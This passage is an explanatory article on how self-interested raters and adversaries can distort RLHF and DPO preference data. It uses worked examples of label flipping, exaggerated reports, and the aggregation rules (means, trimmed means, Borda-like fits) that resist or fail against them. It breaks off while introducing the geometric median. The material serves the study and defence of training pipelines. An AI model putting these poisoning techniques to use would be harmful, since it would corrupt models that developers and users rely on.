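# Strategic misreporting and adversarial poisoning in preference data

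## How does preference data train a model, and where can a rater distort it?

Preference data records which of two outputs people judge to be better. Once a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has learned to predict text, developers train it further on this data to make its answers more helpful or safer. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A rater is anyone whose judgements enter the training data, such as a contractor, a volunteer, or a user who clicks on the better of two replies. The standard training procedure takes raters' reports at face value.

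A self-interested rater may lie to get a model that better suits their own preferences, which is called strategic misreporting. An adversary wants to damage the model or steer it toward a target, regardless of the consequences, and poisons the training data by corrupting part of it. Researchers have mostly studied the two problems separately. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which lying brings no benefit, and contrasts it with the robust learning methods that others use against adversaries.

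### From comparisons to a trained model

The basic unit of preference data is the pairwise comparison, in which a model produces two answers to the same prompt and a rater reports which is better. Developers like this format because such judgements are often easier to collect than expertly written answers.

Training needs a number for how good each answer is, and a comparison supplies only a winner. The Bradley-Terry model bridges the gap. It gives every answer a reward r and sets the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B at

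P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Only the difference in rewards matters. A difference of 0 means a coin toss, a difference of 1 means that A wins about 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 means about 88%.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard pipeline. The developer first fine-tunes the model on good example answers. The developer then trains a reward model, often a copy of the fine-tuned network with an extra layer that outputs a single number for any prompt and answer. This model is fitted by maximum likelihood, choosing the settings that make the observed reports most probable, which amounts to minimising the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all comparisons. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language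 model to produce answers with high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model.

Suppose raters compare answers A and B a hundred times and A wins 70. The best-fitting difference in reward is log(70/30), or about 0.85. If ten of the reports for A are replaced with false reports for B, A wins only 60 and the difference falls by more than half, to log(60/40), or about 0.41. The false reports can also distort the rewards for answers that nobody has rated, because a reward model generalises from the answers it has seen.

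Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model. It starts from a known result about the reinforcement-learning step: for any reward r, the best model gives an answer a probability proportional to the starting model's probability times exp(r/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. One can run this backwards and write the reward in terms of the model:

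r(answer) = β log(new probability / starting probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

Bradley-Terry uses only differences between rewards for the same prompt, so the last term cancels. This leaves a loss that the developer can minimise directly on the language model, with the comparisons as data. Each update raises the probability of the winning answer and lowers that of the losing one, and the update is larger when the model's current ranking of the pair disagrees with the rater's. This helps a dishonest rater, because a false report that contradicts what the model has learned from honest ones gets more weight than a report that agrees with it, though the weight is capped.

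Both routes are in current use. *Jais 2* (2026), the report on a family of open Arabic-centred models, describes running DPO on more than 200,000 preference pairs. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes DPO on a fixed dataset for the larger of its two models, followed by online DPO, with other language models as judges. The recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) ends with reinforcement learning against a ready-made open reward model and uses no new human labels. Dishonest human ratings can still affect models trained with such judges or reward models, through the data used to build them.

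### Pooled reports are votes

The Bradley-Terry model assumes one underlying reward and treats disagreement as noise around it, but raters often disagree because they want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users report whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users are well off and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which helps the majority a little and hurts poorer students a great deal. The training data does not record which users are rich or poor, so the fitting procedure has to combine their conflicting preferences into a single reward.

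Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted rewards rank answers exactly as a voting rule called Borda count would. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer, taken over all the other answers. The rankings match because, at the best fit, the average win rate that the rewards predict for an answer must equal its average win rate in the raters' reports. The predicted rate rises with the reward, so an answer with a higher win rate gets a higher reward.

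*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the result holds under ideal conditions, where the developer knows the true split of opinion on every pair of answers and each answer can take any reward, regardless of the rewards given to the others. Real reward models are trained on a small sample of pairs and score all answers with one network, so Borda count only approximates what they do. If the developer first replaces each split vote with the majority's choice, as many do, the ranking instead follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority contests they win.

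Voting theorists have long known that Borda count can reward a false ballot, and Siththaranjan and colleagues apply this result to raters. An example with three raters and four answers shows how it works. Two raters rank the answers A, B, C, D from best to worst, and the third ranks them B, A, C, D. Each answer is in nine comparisons, three per rater. With honest reports, A wins eight and B wins seven, so A gets the highest reward. If the third rater instead puts A last by reporting B, C, D, A, then A drops to six wins, B still has seven, and the model learns to favour B. The third rater reported the comparison between A and B honestly and lied only about A against C and A against D, where honest answers would have kept A ahead.

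When raters can choose what to compare, those who understand the rule can shape the outcome through the comparisons they supply as well as the labels they give (An and Du, 2026, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*).

Under some conditions, however, raters cannot gain by lying. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study a model that meets the same mix of questions in use as in training, with raters whose preferences are linear in a fixed set of features. They prove that a model fitted to pooled reports then has the same average effect on people as a lottery that draws a rater at random for each question and does what that rater would choose. If raters also choose without noise, the procedure is strategyproof, meaning that honest reporting is at least as good for each rater as any lie, whatever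 the others report. In the three-rater example, claiming to prefer C to A would gain the liar nothing under such a lottery, because it would only make the model pick C over A a third of the time when those two were the options, and the liar prefers A.

Both results can be right, and the difference seems to lie in what happens after the fit. Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse a model that keeps the fitted probabilities and chooses between two options at random in those proportions. Reinforcement learning instead shifts the model toward the answers with the highest reward, and Halpern and colleagues note that when this optimization is strong, even a small difference in reward moves a lot of probability. The closer training comes to always choosing the highest-reward answer, the more a rater can gain by rating a competing answer lower than they honestly would. I would not read Wojtowicz and colleagues'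 result as a general assurance about RLHF.

### Five raters choose a tone

A simpler setting makes the arithmetic of lying easier to follow. Five raters decide how warm a model's tone should be, on a line where higher numbers mean warmer. Each has an ideal point, the tone that rater likes best, and wants the result as close to it as possible. The ideal points are 0, 1, 5, 6 and 10. An aggregation rule turns the five reports into one tone, and three rules will matter:

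- The mean adds the reports and divides by their number. Honest reports give 22/5 = 4.4.
- The median is the middle report when all stand in order. Here it is 5.
- The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of reports at each end and averages the rest. Without the lowest and the highest, 1, 5 and 6 remain, and their mean is 4.

Much of machine learning relies on the mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if raters give numerical scores and the developer fits them by least squares, the learned score is the raters' average. Systems that spread training over many machines have also commonly averaged the machines' proposed updates.

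The rater at 6 finds 4.4 too cold. The other four reports add up to 16, and the total must be 30 for the mean to equal 6, so the rater reports 14 and gets a tone of exactly 6. The rater doesn't need to know the other reports precisely, because any report between 6 and 22 brings the mean closer to 6 than an honest report would.

An adversary in the same position can use the same calculation to produce any result. To set the tone at 1,000, the adversary reports 5,000 − 16 = 4,984. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves a general version of this for distributed training. If a rule is a weighted sum of the inputs and no weight is zero, one participant who knows the other inputs can make it produce any output. Adding honest participants does not help, since the liar can report a bigger number. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*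 (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) calls such a rule "arbitrarily manipulable" by a single voter. The mean therefore fails against both kinds of rater because a single report can move it to any value, whether that is a self-interested rater's ideal point or an adversary's chosen target.

If all five raters lie at once, each expecting the others to be honest, they report −22, −16, 8, 14 and 38. The lies cancel out, and the mean is 4.4 again. But if the rater at 0 stays honest while the other four lie, the tone rises to 8.8, and the honest rater ends up furthest from their ideal point. The reports also can't settle, because whoever revises last can always move the mean to their own ideal point.

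A more practical objection is that real rating scales have ends, which limit an adversary's influence. On a scale from 0 to 10, an adversary who replaces the rater at 6 can move the mean only between 3.2 and 5.2. The self-interested rater still gains by exaggerating, because reporting 10 gives a mean of 5.2, which is closer to 6 than the 4.4 from an honest report. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) has a similar case, in which a rater who thinks an answer deserves a 3 expects two others to give it a 6. Reporting 0 lowers the average from 5 to 4. Voters dividing a budget can gain by exaggerating too. In an example from *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (2025), one voter wants to split money 75 to 25 between two projects, and another wants to give everything to the second. By claiming to want everything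 for the first, the first voter moves the average split from 37.5–62.5 to 50–50, which is closer to the split they want.

Pairwise comparisons limit a rater to answering A or B, but a rater who always favours the same feature over many comparisons can convey as extreme a preference as one who reports a very large number. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that neither of two published RLHF methods designed for raters who disagree is strategyproof. For one of the methods, they construct a worst case in which a single rater, at odds with all the others, uses pairwise choices to feign a strong preference about a feature that no rater cares about. The resulting model is almost as bad for the group as a model can be.

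## What separates a self-interested rater from an adversary?

In the worst case that Kleine Buening and colleagues constructed, one self-interested rater did about as much damage as an adversary could have, so the size of the damage doesn't distinguish the two. They differ in why they misreport. Researchers also define a safe aggregation rule in two ways. Economists consider a rule safe if no rater can gain by lying, while statisticians consider it safe if a limited number of bad reports can't move the result far.

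### Honesty as the best choice

Let h be a rater's honest report, r any other report that the rater could submit, and X the reports of everyone else. Write f for the aggregation rule and U for the value that the rater places on the outcome, payments included. The rule is strategyproof if

U(f(h, X)) ≥ U(f(r, X))

for every rater, every false report r and every X.

Kleine Buening and colleagues adapt this to RLHF. A rater's value is the expected reward that the trained model earns under that rater's own reward function. Raters choose with some randomness under the Bradley-Terry model, so the inequality compares the rater's average value when their labels follow their true rewards with the average when their labels follow false ones. The comparisons stay fixed. The researchers use averages to avoid confusing lying with a rater's correction of a chance label.

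Whether a rule is strategyproof also depends on which lies raters can tell. Wojtowicz and colleagues use this to explain why their case is strategyproof even though Kleine Buening and colleagues found manipulation. When raters choose with noise, a liar can misstate how strongly they prefer an answer by picking it more or less often, while without noise a liar can only misstate which answer they prefer. As choices become less noisy, the trained model's average effect approaches that of the strategyproof rule exponentially fast.

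Because the inequality must hold for every X, it holds even when all the other raters are lying, so no rater has to guess how many others are honest. A weaker form of incentive compatibility requires only that honesty be the best choice when the others are honest. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* describes a 2026 payment scheme that rewards participants in a shared training project when their labels agree. If two labels are equally common and honest participants err 10% of the time, an honest participant agrees with another honest one in 82% of cases, but with a malicious one who flips every label in only 18%. Once half the participants are malicious, honest labeling no longer earns more than flipping every label.

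Exact strategyproofness is hard to achieve, so researchers often settle for an approximate version. A rule is epsilon-strategyproof if

U(f(h, X)) ≥ U(f(r, X)) − ε,

which means that no rater can gain more than ε by lying. Take the mean on a tone scale from 0 to 10, and measure value by closeness to the rater's ideal point. With five raters, one report moves the mean by at most 2, so no lie can gain more than 2. With 1,000 raters, no lie can gain more than 0.01.

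*Strategyproof Learning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) uses a ratio instead. A rule is α-strategyproof if an honest report leaves the outcome at most 1 + α times as far from the rater's ideal as the best lie would, up to an error that shrinks as the rater answers more questions. In the five-rater example, the outcome is 1.6 from the ideal of the rater at 6 after an honest report and 0.8 from it after a report of 10, so α must be at least 1. If the scale has no ends, the best lie cuts the distance to zero and no α is large enough.

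### A share of the reports can be anything

Robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay reliable when part of the data is bad, starts from the number of corrupted reports and doesn't consider motives. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) describes the strong contamination model, in which an adversary inspects n honest data points drawn from a single distribution, then replaces up to a fraction η of them with arbitrary values.

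The statistician Peter Huber's older model has a weaker adversary, who can only add bad points. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) explains that this adversary chooses them without seeing the honest ones. Someone who registers fake accounts and votes without seeing the honest votes is close to Huber's adversary, while someone who breaks into the database and rewrites selected votes is closer to the strong adversary.

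*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) distinguishes attacks that flip labels from attacks that inject new records, and both from random annotation mistakes. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that some researchers let the adversary rewrite the compared answers as well as the labels in its share of the data, while others let it only flip labels.

In distributed computing, a "Byzantine" participant is one who may behave in any way at all. Machine learning researchers usually let such a participant send arbitrary updates to the shared model, whereas a preference rater may have only two buttons to press. Restricting people to supplying data doesn't always remove the threat, however. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) prove that an attacker can reproduce any attack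 made through arbitrary updates with poisoned data alone, in systems that train a personal model for each user alongside a shared one and that learn accurately from enough honest data.

The usual summary of a rule's resistance is its breakdown point. Davies and Gather, in *The Breakdown Point*, trace the idea to work by Hampel in 1968 and 1971, and the version for finite samples to Donoho and Huber in the early 1980s. In the notation of *Breakdown and Groups*, slightly simplified, it is

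breakdown point = (1/n) × the smallest k for which altering k data points can push the output arbitrarily far.

An adversary who controls one of n reports can move the mean anywhere, so the fraction needed is 1/n. For the median of the five tone reports, the fraction is 3/5. If an adversary replaces the reports at 0 and 1 with enormous numbers, the median rises from 5 to 10, the highest remaining honest report. With a third report, the adversary can move the median anywhere.

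The breakdown point is a crude measure, because the median in this example doubled without breaking down, so statisticians also bound the error below that point. Kamath gives a bound for the median of n points when the honest ones follow a bell curve with variance 1. If the corrupted share η is below one third, then with high probability the error is at most a constant times (1/√n + η). More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so an adversary that controls a fixed share of the data keeps its influence as the dataset grows.

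The definition of the breakdown point also requires unbounded outputs. A tone scale from 0 to 10 is bounded, so even the mean never breaks down in the formal sense. Rewards are unbounded, but their breakdown point can be misleading. Suppose again that answer A wins 70 of 100 comparisons against B. If an adversary changes the 30 reports that favor B, A wins every comparison and the best-fitting difference in reward becomes infinite, so the breakdown point is 30%. But changing 21 of the reports that favor A would make B the winner, which would matter more to most developers.

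### What each model takes for granted

| | Self-interested rater | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Who may deviate | Any rater, or all of them at once | A party that controls a limited share of the reports |
| Assumed of everyone else | Nothing, if the rule is strategyproof | Honest reporting |
| What counts as failure | A lie that pays | A large error in the result |
| Effect of payments | They can make honesty the best choice | None |

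A self-interested rater and an adversary can both know the other reports, so this knowledge doesn't distinguish them. The strong adversary sees all the honest data before acting, and the strategic user in *Strategyproof Learning* knows what everyone else has submitted.

The strategic model requires the designer to know something about what people want. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) surveys research on people who change the facts they present to an algorithm, for example by opening extra credit accounts before applying for a loan. Most of that research assumes the designer knows how much people value a good decision and how much money or effort it takes them to change their data. Research on strategic raters makes similar assumptions, such as that every rater wants the result to be as close as possible to their own ideal point. If raters want something else, the proof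 that they will report honestly may no longer apply. A bound on the damage an adversary can do instead requires a limit on how many reports are bad, whatever the motives behind them.

Payments are the clearest test of whether a rater is better modelled as self-interested or as an adversary. *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (Chen and Wang, 2026) studies participants who train a shared model by exchanging updates with their neighbours. A participant who multiplies their own updates by a factor a > 1 pulls the model toward their own data. When N participants estimate an average together, this multiplies the cheater's long-run squared error by (N/(a + N − 1))². With five participants and a factor of 5, the cheater's error falls to about 31% of its original value, while the group's error rises.

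Chen and Wang propose payments between participants to discourage cheating. They prove that, with these payments, the incentive to cheat shrinks to zero as training goes on, and a cheater's total gain stays finite however long training lasts. The payments deter participants who weigh them against the benefit of a better model, but an adversary would pay and keep cheating.

The right aggregation rule can leave a self-interested rater with no reason to lie. An adversary still wants to do harm under a new rule and looks for the most damaging report it allows, so changing the rule may well change what the adversary submits and how much harm it does.

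### When most raters are strategic

In *Strategyproof Learning*, Farhadkhani and colleagues call strategyproofness "orthogonal" to Byzantine resistance, meaning that the two properties are separate, complementary and equally important. They argue that users pursuing their own goals are probably more common than users trying to cause maximum damage, and point to the activists, companies and politicians who want recommendation systems to promote their views.

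Their main objection is that methods for resisting Byzantine participants usually rely on the vast majority being honest. That assumption justifies throwing out reports that lie far from the rest, but if most raters are strategic, there is no honest majority to compare an outlier with. Suppose 50 of 1,000 raters are adversaries and another 300 exaggerate to get their way. The dishonest share is then 35%, so Kamath's guarantee for the median, which requires a share below one third, no longer applies, even though only 5% of the raters meant any harm. The result might still be acceptable, since people who exaggerate don't coordinate to do the worst possible damage.

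Farhadkhani and colleagues add that discarding outliers can be unfair even when everyone is honest. In a heated political debate, the reports furthest from the rest may come from a minority with unusual views, and removing them silences that minority. The basic contamination model cannot represent this problem because it assumes that all honest data comes from one distribution.

Computer scientists had met the honest-majority problem much earlier, in networks that no single organisation controls. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, designed a backup service in which people's computers store one another's files. The standard theory of Byzantine faults requires a cap on the number of computers that deviate from the rules. Such a cap is unrealistic when every owner might benefit from cheating. A theory that considers only selfish owners is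 no safer, because a single broken machine may behave in ways that it doesn't allow for. Aiyer and colleagues therefore sort participants into three classes:

- Byzantine participants may deviate in any way and for any reason, including malice, a fault or a misconfiguration.
- Altruistic participants follow the rules even when breaking them would pay.
- Rational participants break the rules if and only if they gain by it, according to preferences that the designer knows.

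Aiyer and colleagues' design allows slightly under a third of the participants to be Byzantine and treats the rest as rational, so it does not rely on altruists. If the scheme is applied to preference data, a rater who clicks at random out of boredom may count as Byzantine without wishing anyone harm. Raters who collude also count as Byzantine, even if each one is acting out of self-interest. Strategyproofness, as defined above, compares one rater's honest report with that same rater's lies, so it does not rule out lies that benefit raters only when several tell them together.

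"Altruistic" here means only obedient. *Byzantine Game Theory* (Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) notes that other researchers use the word for people who are better off when others are. A rater who is altruistic in that sense could still lie if the lie would give other people a better model.

### Is a self-interested rater only a weak adversary?

An adversary in these models can submit anything, including whatever a self-interested rater would submit. Even so, a defence against adversaries may not cover self-interested raters.

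*Adversaries with Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) develops this idea for image classifiers, where an opponent alters an image slightly so that a trained classifier gets it wrong. The usual defence, adversarial training, treats every mistake as a success for the opponent. The paper instead describes an opponent by a table that lists, for each true class, which wrong classes would benefit the opponent. Someone who tampers with road signs, for instance, might gain more from making "stop" look like "yield" than from making one turn sign look like another.

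The developer chooses a set of plausible tables, each listing what an opponent gains from the classifier's mistakes, and trains the classifier against the worst table in the set. If the set contains only a table in which the opponent gains nothing, this is ordinary training. If the set contains every possible table, this is adversarial training, because in the worst table the opponent gains from every mistake.

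In the experiments, preparing for a full adversary lowered accuracy when there was no attack or the opponent had narrower aims. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, an ordinary network classified 93.1% of unaltered images correctly, while an adversarially trained one classified 79.8% correctly. The adversarially trained network's accuracy was 45.5% under attack from a full adversary and averaged 69.9% against opponents with only one useful wrong answer for each class. Training a network against such an opponent's exact incentives raised accuracy by at least another 6 points on average, whether the opponent was strong or weak.

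Less precise knowledge of the opponent's incentives also helped. In one test, the developer knew only that the opponent wanted to turn animals into vehicles or vehicles into animals. Training with this knowledge raised accuracy against the worst such opponent from 67.4% to 73.4%, and accuracy on unaltered images from 79.8% to 85.1%. But the same network was only 33.4% accurate against a full adversary, compared with 45.5% after adversarial training, so a wrong guess about incentives can reduce accuracy considerably.

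These attacks alter the inputs to a trained classifier, whereas a dishonest rater corrupts the labels used to train a model, so we can learn little about preference data from the percentages. The idea that one kind of opponent is a special case of the other applies more generally. In the image experiments, the same is true of the defences, because the developer always measures success by accuracy, and so a guarantee that holds against every opponent also holds against each particular one.

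A defense against an adversary works if the result stays close to what honest reports would have produced, while a defense against self-interested raters works if no rater can get a result they prefer by lying. The first kind offers some protection against self-interested raters too, because a limit on how far one report can move the result also limits what a rater can gain from a single lie.

But that rule only limits how much one rater can gain or damage by lying, and it still leaves every rater with a reason to lie. Suppose 1,000 raters score the tone from 0 to 10, of whom 900 have an ideal point of 6 and 100 have an ideal point of 5. Honest reports give a mean of 5.9. Each rater at 6 can raise the mean slightly by reporting 10, and each rater at 5 can lower it slightly by reporting 0. None of them expects to gain more than 0.005. If they all do it, the mean is 9, which is much worse for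 everyone than the honest result.

Strategyproofness doesn't guarantee robustness to an adversary either. A rule that always adopts the report of one fixed rater is strategyproof, because that rater gets what they ask for and no one else can affect the result. But an adversary who controlled that rater would have full control of the model.

The distinction is easy to lose in practice. An and Du discuss strategic feedback and poisoning under one heading. They also describe work by Li, Shah and Giusti, who train a neural network to count votes while an attacker alters ballots to flip the outcome. Such training can lower the share of attacks that succeed, but An and Du point out that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem still applies. With three or more possible outcomes, under any deterministic rule that can produce each of them and isn't a dictatorship, some rater can gain by lying in some situation.

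### Attackers with a goal

An adversary can have a specific goal, and many do. A company that floods a training set with praise for its own product has a favourite outcome, just as the rater at 6 does. Aiyer and colleagues allow for such goals, since their Byzantine participants may be pursuing an "unknown utility function", such as one that assigns value to harm.

Someone who causes harm on purpose can still be self-interested rather than an adversary. Chen and Wang give the example of a firm that adds noise to the data it shares to make its competitors' models worse. The firm does this for commercial advantage, and a large enough payment could persuade it to stop. *A Truthful Mechanism Design for Distributed Optimisation Algorithms in Networks* (2025) considers similar participants, who try to benefit themselves and hurt others at the same time.

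*Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan, 2025) models bidders who care first about their own payoff and, when that is equal, prefer outcomes that leave others worse off. The paper cites the 2020 Israeli 5G auction, in which the Cellcom group paid 30% more than a rival for an inferior package. Cellcom's chief executive complained that the other bidders had chosen to hurt the company.

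In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, which normally makes honest bidding the best choice. But a spiteful bidder who is going to lose can bid just below the winner and drive up the price at no cost. Aradhye and colleagues prove that only one family of auctions both prevents this and never leaves an honest bidder worse off for taking part. In these auctions, the seller approaches the bidders in a fixed order and offers each one a fixed price until someone accepts. If the auction must also treat all bidders alike, or must never pass over a higher bidder for a lower one, the only version left never sells the item.

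A designer can treat bidders' malice as one more preference, but in this case making honesty the best choice rules out almost every useful auction. These bidders are still mild compared with an adversary, because none of them would give up any of their own payoff to hurt a rival.

No incentive the system offers will change an adversary's mind, so whether a rater is an adversary depends on the system as well as the person. Suppose a contractor earns $20 for a batch of comparisons and loses it if the platform catches them lying. If the platform is likely to catch a lie, a contractor who would pay $5 for a slightly warmer tone has good reason to be honest. A company that expects $50,000 in extra sales from a biased model does not, and the developer should treat it as an adversary even though its motive is ordinary self-interest. Under a strategyproof rule, the company's best tactic might be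 to ask for the bias it wants. The developer could guess the company's aim and defend only against that, but the drop to 33.4% in the image experiments shows the risk of guessing wrong.

The company might also pay other raters to vote for its product. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer compare Byzantine votes to bought ones, where the limit on corrupted votes corresponds to the briber's budget. The bribed raters still respond to money, so a platform could perhaps win them back by offering more, but this would not sway the company that bribed them.

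## Why do trimmed means and geometric medians limit poisoning but still reward lying?

One bad report can ruin an average, so trimmed means and geometric medians limit how much any single report counts. A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest reports, while a geometric median gives every report the same pull on the result, however far away it lies. Both stop a small group of adversaries from moving the result very far, but a self-interested rater can still get a better result for themselves by lying.

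### Trimming the five raters

If all five raters in the tone example are honest, dropping the highest and lowest reports gives a result of 4. False reports change that result as follows.

| What changes | Reports in order | Reports kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, 1, 5, 6, 10 | 1, 5, 6 | 4 |
| An adversary replaces the rater at 0 | 1, 5, 6, 10, 1,000 | 5, 6, 10 | 7 |
| Adversaries replace the raters at 0 and 1 | 5, 6, 10, 1,000, 1,000 | 6, 10, 1,000 | 338.67 |
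| The rater at 6 reports 10 | 0, 1, 5, 10, 10 | 1, 5, 10 | 5.33 |

A single adversary can move the tone at most from 4 to 7. Reporting a million instead of 1,000 would change nothing, because the rule discards the number either way. Under the plain mean, the same report of 1,000 would have produced a tone of 204.4. Two adversaries can break the rule, because it drops only one report at the top and keeps the other, so the breakdown point is 2/5. In general, it takes k + 1 adversaries to break a trimmed mean that drops k reports at each end.

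The rater at 6 dislikes the honest result of 4 and gets 5.33 by reporting 10. With the other four reports fixed at 0, 1, 5 and 10, the rule keeps any report r between 0 and 10, and the result is (1 + 5 + r)/3. Each extra point of exaggeration therefore raises the tone by a third of a point. Above 10, the rule discards the liar's report but keeps the other rater's 10, so the result stays at 5.33. A discarded report still affects the result because the rule discards it in place of another report, which then counts. The lone adversary moved the tone from 4 to 7 in the same way.

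The raters at 1 and 5 can gain too. The rater at 5 gets a tone of exactly 5 by reporting 8, and the rater at 1 lowers the tone to 3.67 by reporting 0. Trimming targets reports that look extreme, but here only the moderate raters can gain by lying. The raters at 0 and 10, whose reports the rule discards, have nothing to gain.

### A cap on influence is a cap on gain

A short derivation shows why a limit on one report's influence also limits what a rater can gain by lying. Suppose that changing one report can never move the result by more than δ, and that raters care only about the distance between the result and their ideal point. Let h be a rater's ideal point, r any lie and X the other reports. Going from the honest result to h by way of the dishonest one can't be shorter than going directly, so

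|f(h, X) − h| ≤ |f(h, X) − f(r, X)| + |f(r, X) − h| ≤ δ + |f(r, X) − h|.

The best lie brings the result at most δ closer to the ideal point than honest reporting does, so the rule is epsilon-strategyproof with ε = δ.

A trimmed mean of n reports drops the k lowest and the k highest. One rater can shift it by at most the distance between the k-th lowest and k-th highest of the other raters' reports, divided by n − 2k. If the rater at 6 is the possible liar, this limit is (10 − 0)/3, or 3.33, and the actual gain was 1.33. With 1,000 raters on a scale from 0 to 10 and 100 reports dropped at each end, δ is at most 10/800, or 0.0125, compared with 0.01 for the plain mean. Trimming can raise the limit because each remaining report carries more weight, though in practice the remaining reports usually span less than the full scale.

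A small cap may be enough to deter lying when lying is hard. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that a rater needs information about the other raters and some computation to lie well, and risks exposure, so a rater with almost nothing to gain may not bother. But lying can also be as easy as choosing a higher number. The cap then doesn't guarantee an accurate result, because small lies add up, as they did under the plain mean. If every rater adds 1 to their honest report, the trimmed mean rises by exactly 1, however many raters there are. Trimming doesn't correct this shift because the lies don't make any report stand out.

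Trimming doesn't make lies in opposite directions cancel out either. Suppose 100 raters want a tone of 0, 200 want 5, 600 want 6 and 100 want 10, and the rule drops the 100 lowest and 100 highest reports and averages the rest. Honest reports give a tone of 5.75. A single rater who wants 6 can raise this by 0.005 by reporting 10, and a single rater who wants 5 can lower it by 0.00625 by reporting 0. If all the raters in both groups do this, the tone is 7.5, which is worse for everyone except the 100 raters who want 10.

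The raters at 6 would then find the tone too warm, so they would exaggerate less. In one stable outcome, they all report 8, which produces a tone of exactly 6. That is close to the honest result, but 800 of the 1,000 reports are false. A developer looking at the data would see a group split between reports of 0 and reports of 8 or more, although most of these people wanted 5 or 6.

### Where the lying settles

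The original five raters can reach a stable outcome of the same kind. Suppose they report 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10 on a scale from 0 to 10. The rule keeps 0, 5 and 10, so the result is 5, which is the ideal tone for the rater at 5. The rater at 6 would like a warmer tone but is already reporting the maximum, and any lower number would make the tone colder. The rater at 1 is in the same position at the bottom of the scale. The raters at 0 and 10 can't exaggerate. No rater can gain by changing their own report, so this is an equilibrium in which the raters at 1 and 6 both lie.

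Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019) prove in *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation* that this pattern is general. They study strong equilibria, in which no group of raters can all gain by changing their reports together. Unless the rule trims everything except the middle report, every rater whose ideal point is below the result reports the minimum, and every rater whose ideal point is above it reports the maximum. Only a rater whose ideal point equals the result may report something in between.

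The restriction to strong equilibria matters because trimming also creates some ordinary equilibria that are absurd. If all five raters report 9, the result is 9, and no rater can change it alone because the rule would discard the one differing report. This is not a strong equilibrium, because the raters at 0 and 1 could bring the tone down to 6 by both reporting 0.

In one of Louis and colleagues' examples, five people have ideal points of 5, 15, 25, 65 and 85 on a scale from 0 to 100. Under both the plain mean and the trimmed mean, they report 0, 0, 0, 100 and 100, so the plain mean is 40 and the trimmed mean is 33.3. Trimming changes the result but makes no report more honest. More trimming always moves the equilibrium result closer to the middle rater's ideal point or leaves it unchanged, and it never moves the result closer to the middle of the scale. A designer who trims to get a moderate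 result may therefore get a more extreme one.

People in a laboratory behaved roughly as the theory predicts. Louis and colleagues had 135 students vote in groups of five on a number from 1 to 100, for up to 80 rounds, and paid each student more the closer the group's number was to that student's assigned number. Under the plain mean, votes averaged 20.3 points from the voter's assigned number. The average was 19.5 under the trimmed mean, which was not a significant improvement, and 12.5 when only the median vote counted.

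The students with the most extreme ideal points exaggerated less with trimming, by 16.8 points on average instead of 18.7. But results under the trimmed mean were closer to the equilibrium prediction than to what honest votes would have produced. *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris, 2023), the published version of the study, also reports that trimming raises the average payoff but lowers the smallest one. The students knew everyone's ideal point and watched the votes change on screen, so they could find a good lie more easily than most people who rate a model's answers could.

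Evidence from a real competition is more favourable to trimming. *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026) analysed 29,383 scores from freeski halfpipe, a sport in which judges mark each run out of 100. Before the 2018/19 season, the organisers averaged the scores of five judges. From that season, they used six judges, occasionally seven, and dropped the highest and lowest scores. Before the change, judges gave athletes from their own country 0.365 points more than the rest of the panel did. Afterwards the gap was 0.125 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

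The drop was not statistically significant in the full data, though it was in the men's finals, where the gap fell from 0.635 to 0.105. A larger panel could explain a drop of at most 20%, but the estimated drop was 66%. From 2019/20 the head judge also had an automatic alert for large differences between scores, which may have contributed to the drop.

Krumer and colleagues suggest that reputation may explain why judges would become more honest even though the rule still rewards exaggeration. The published official results show each judge's scores with the discarded ones struck out, so a judge whose scores are often discarded may look biased. An anonymous contractor comparing chatbot answers has much less reason to worry about looking biased, unless the platform tracks how often they disagree with other people.

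### Equal pulls

A tone is a single number, but raters usually care about several things at once, such as warmth, length and caution. A report is then a point in a space with one dimension for each. The geometric median of n reports x₁, …, xₙ is the point z that minimises the total distance to them,

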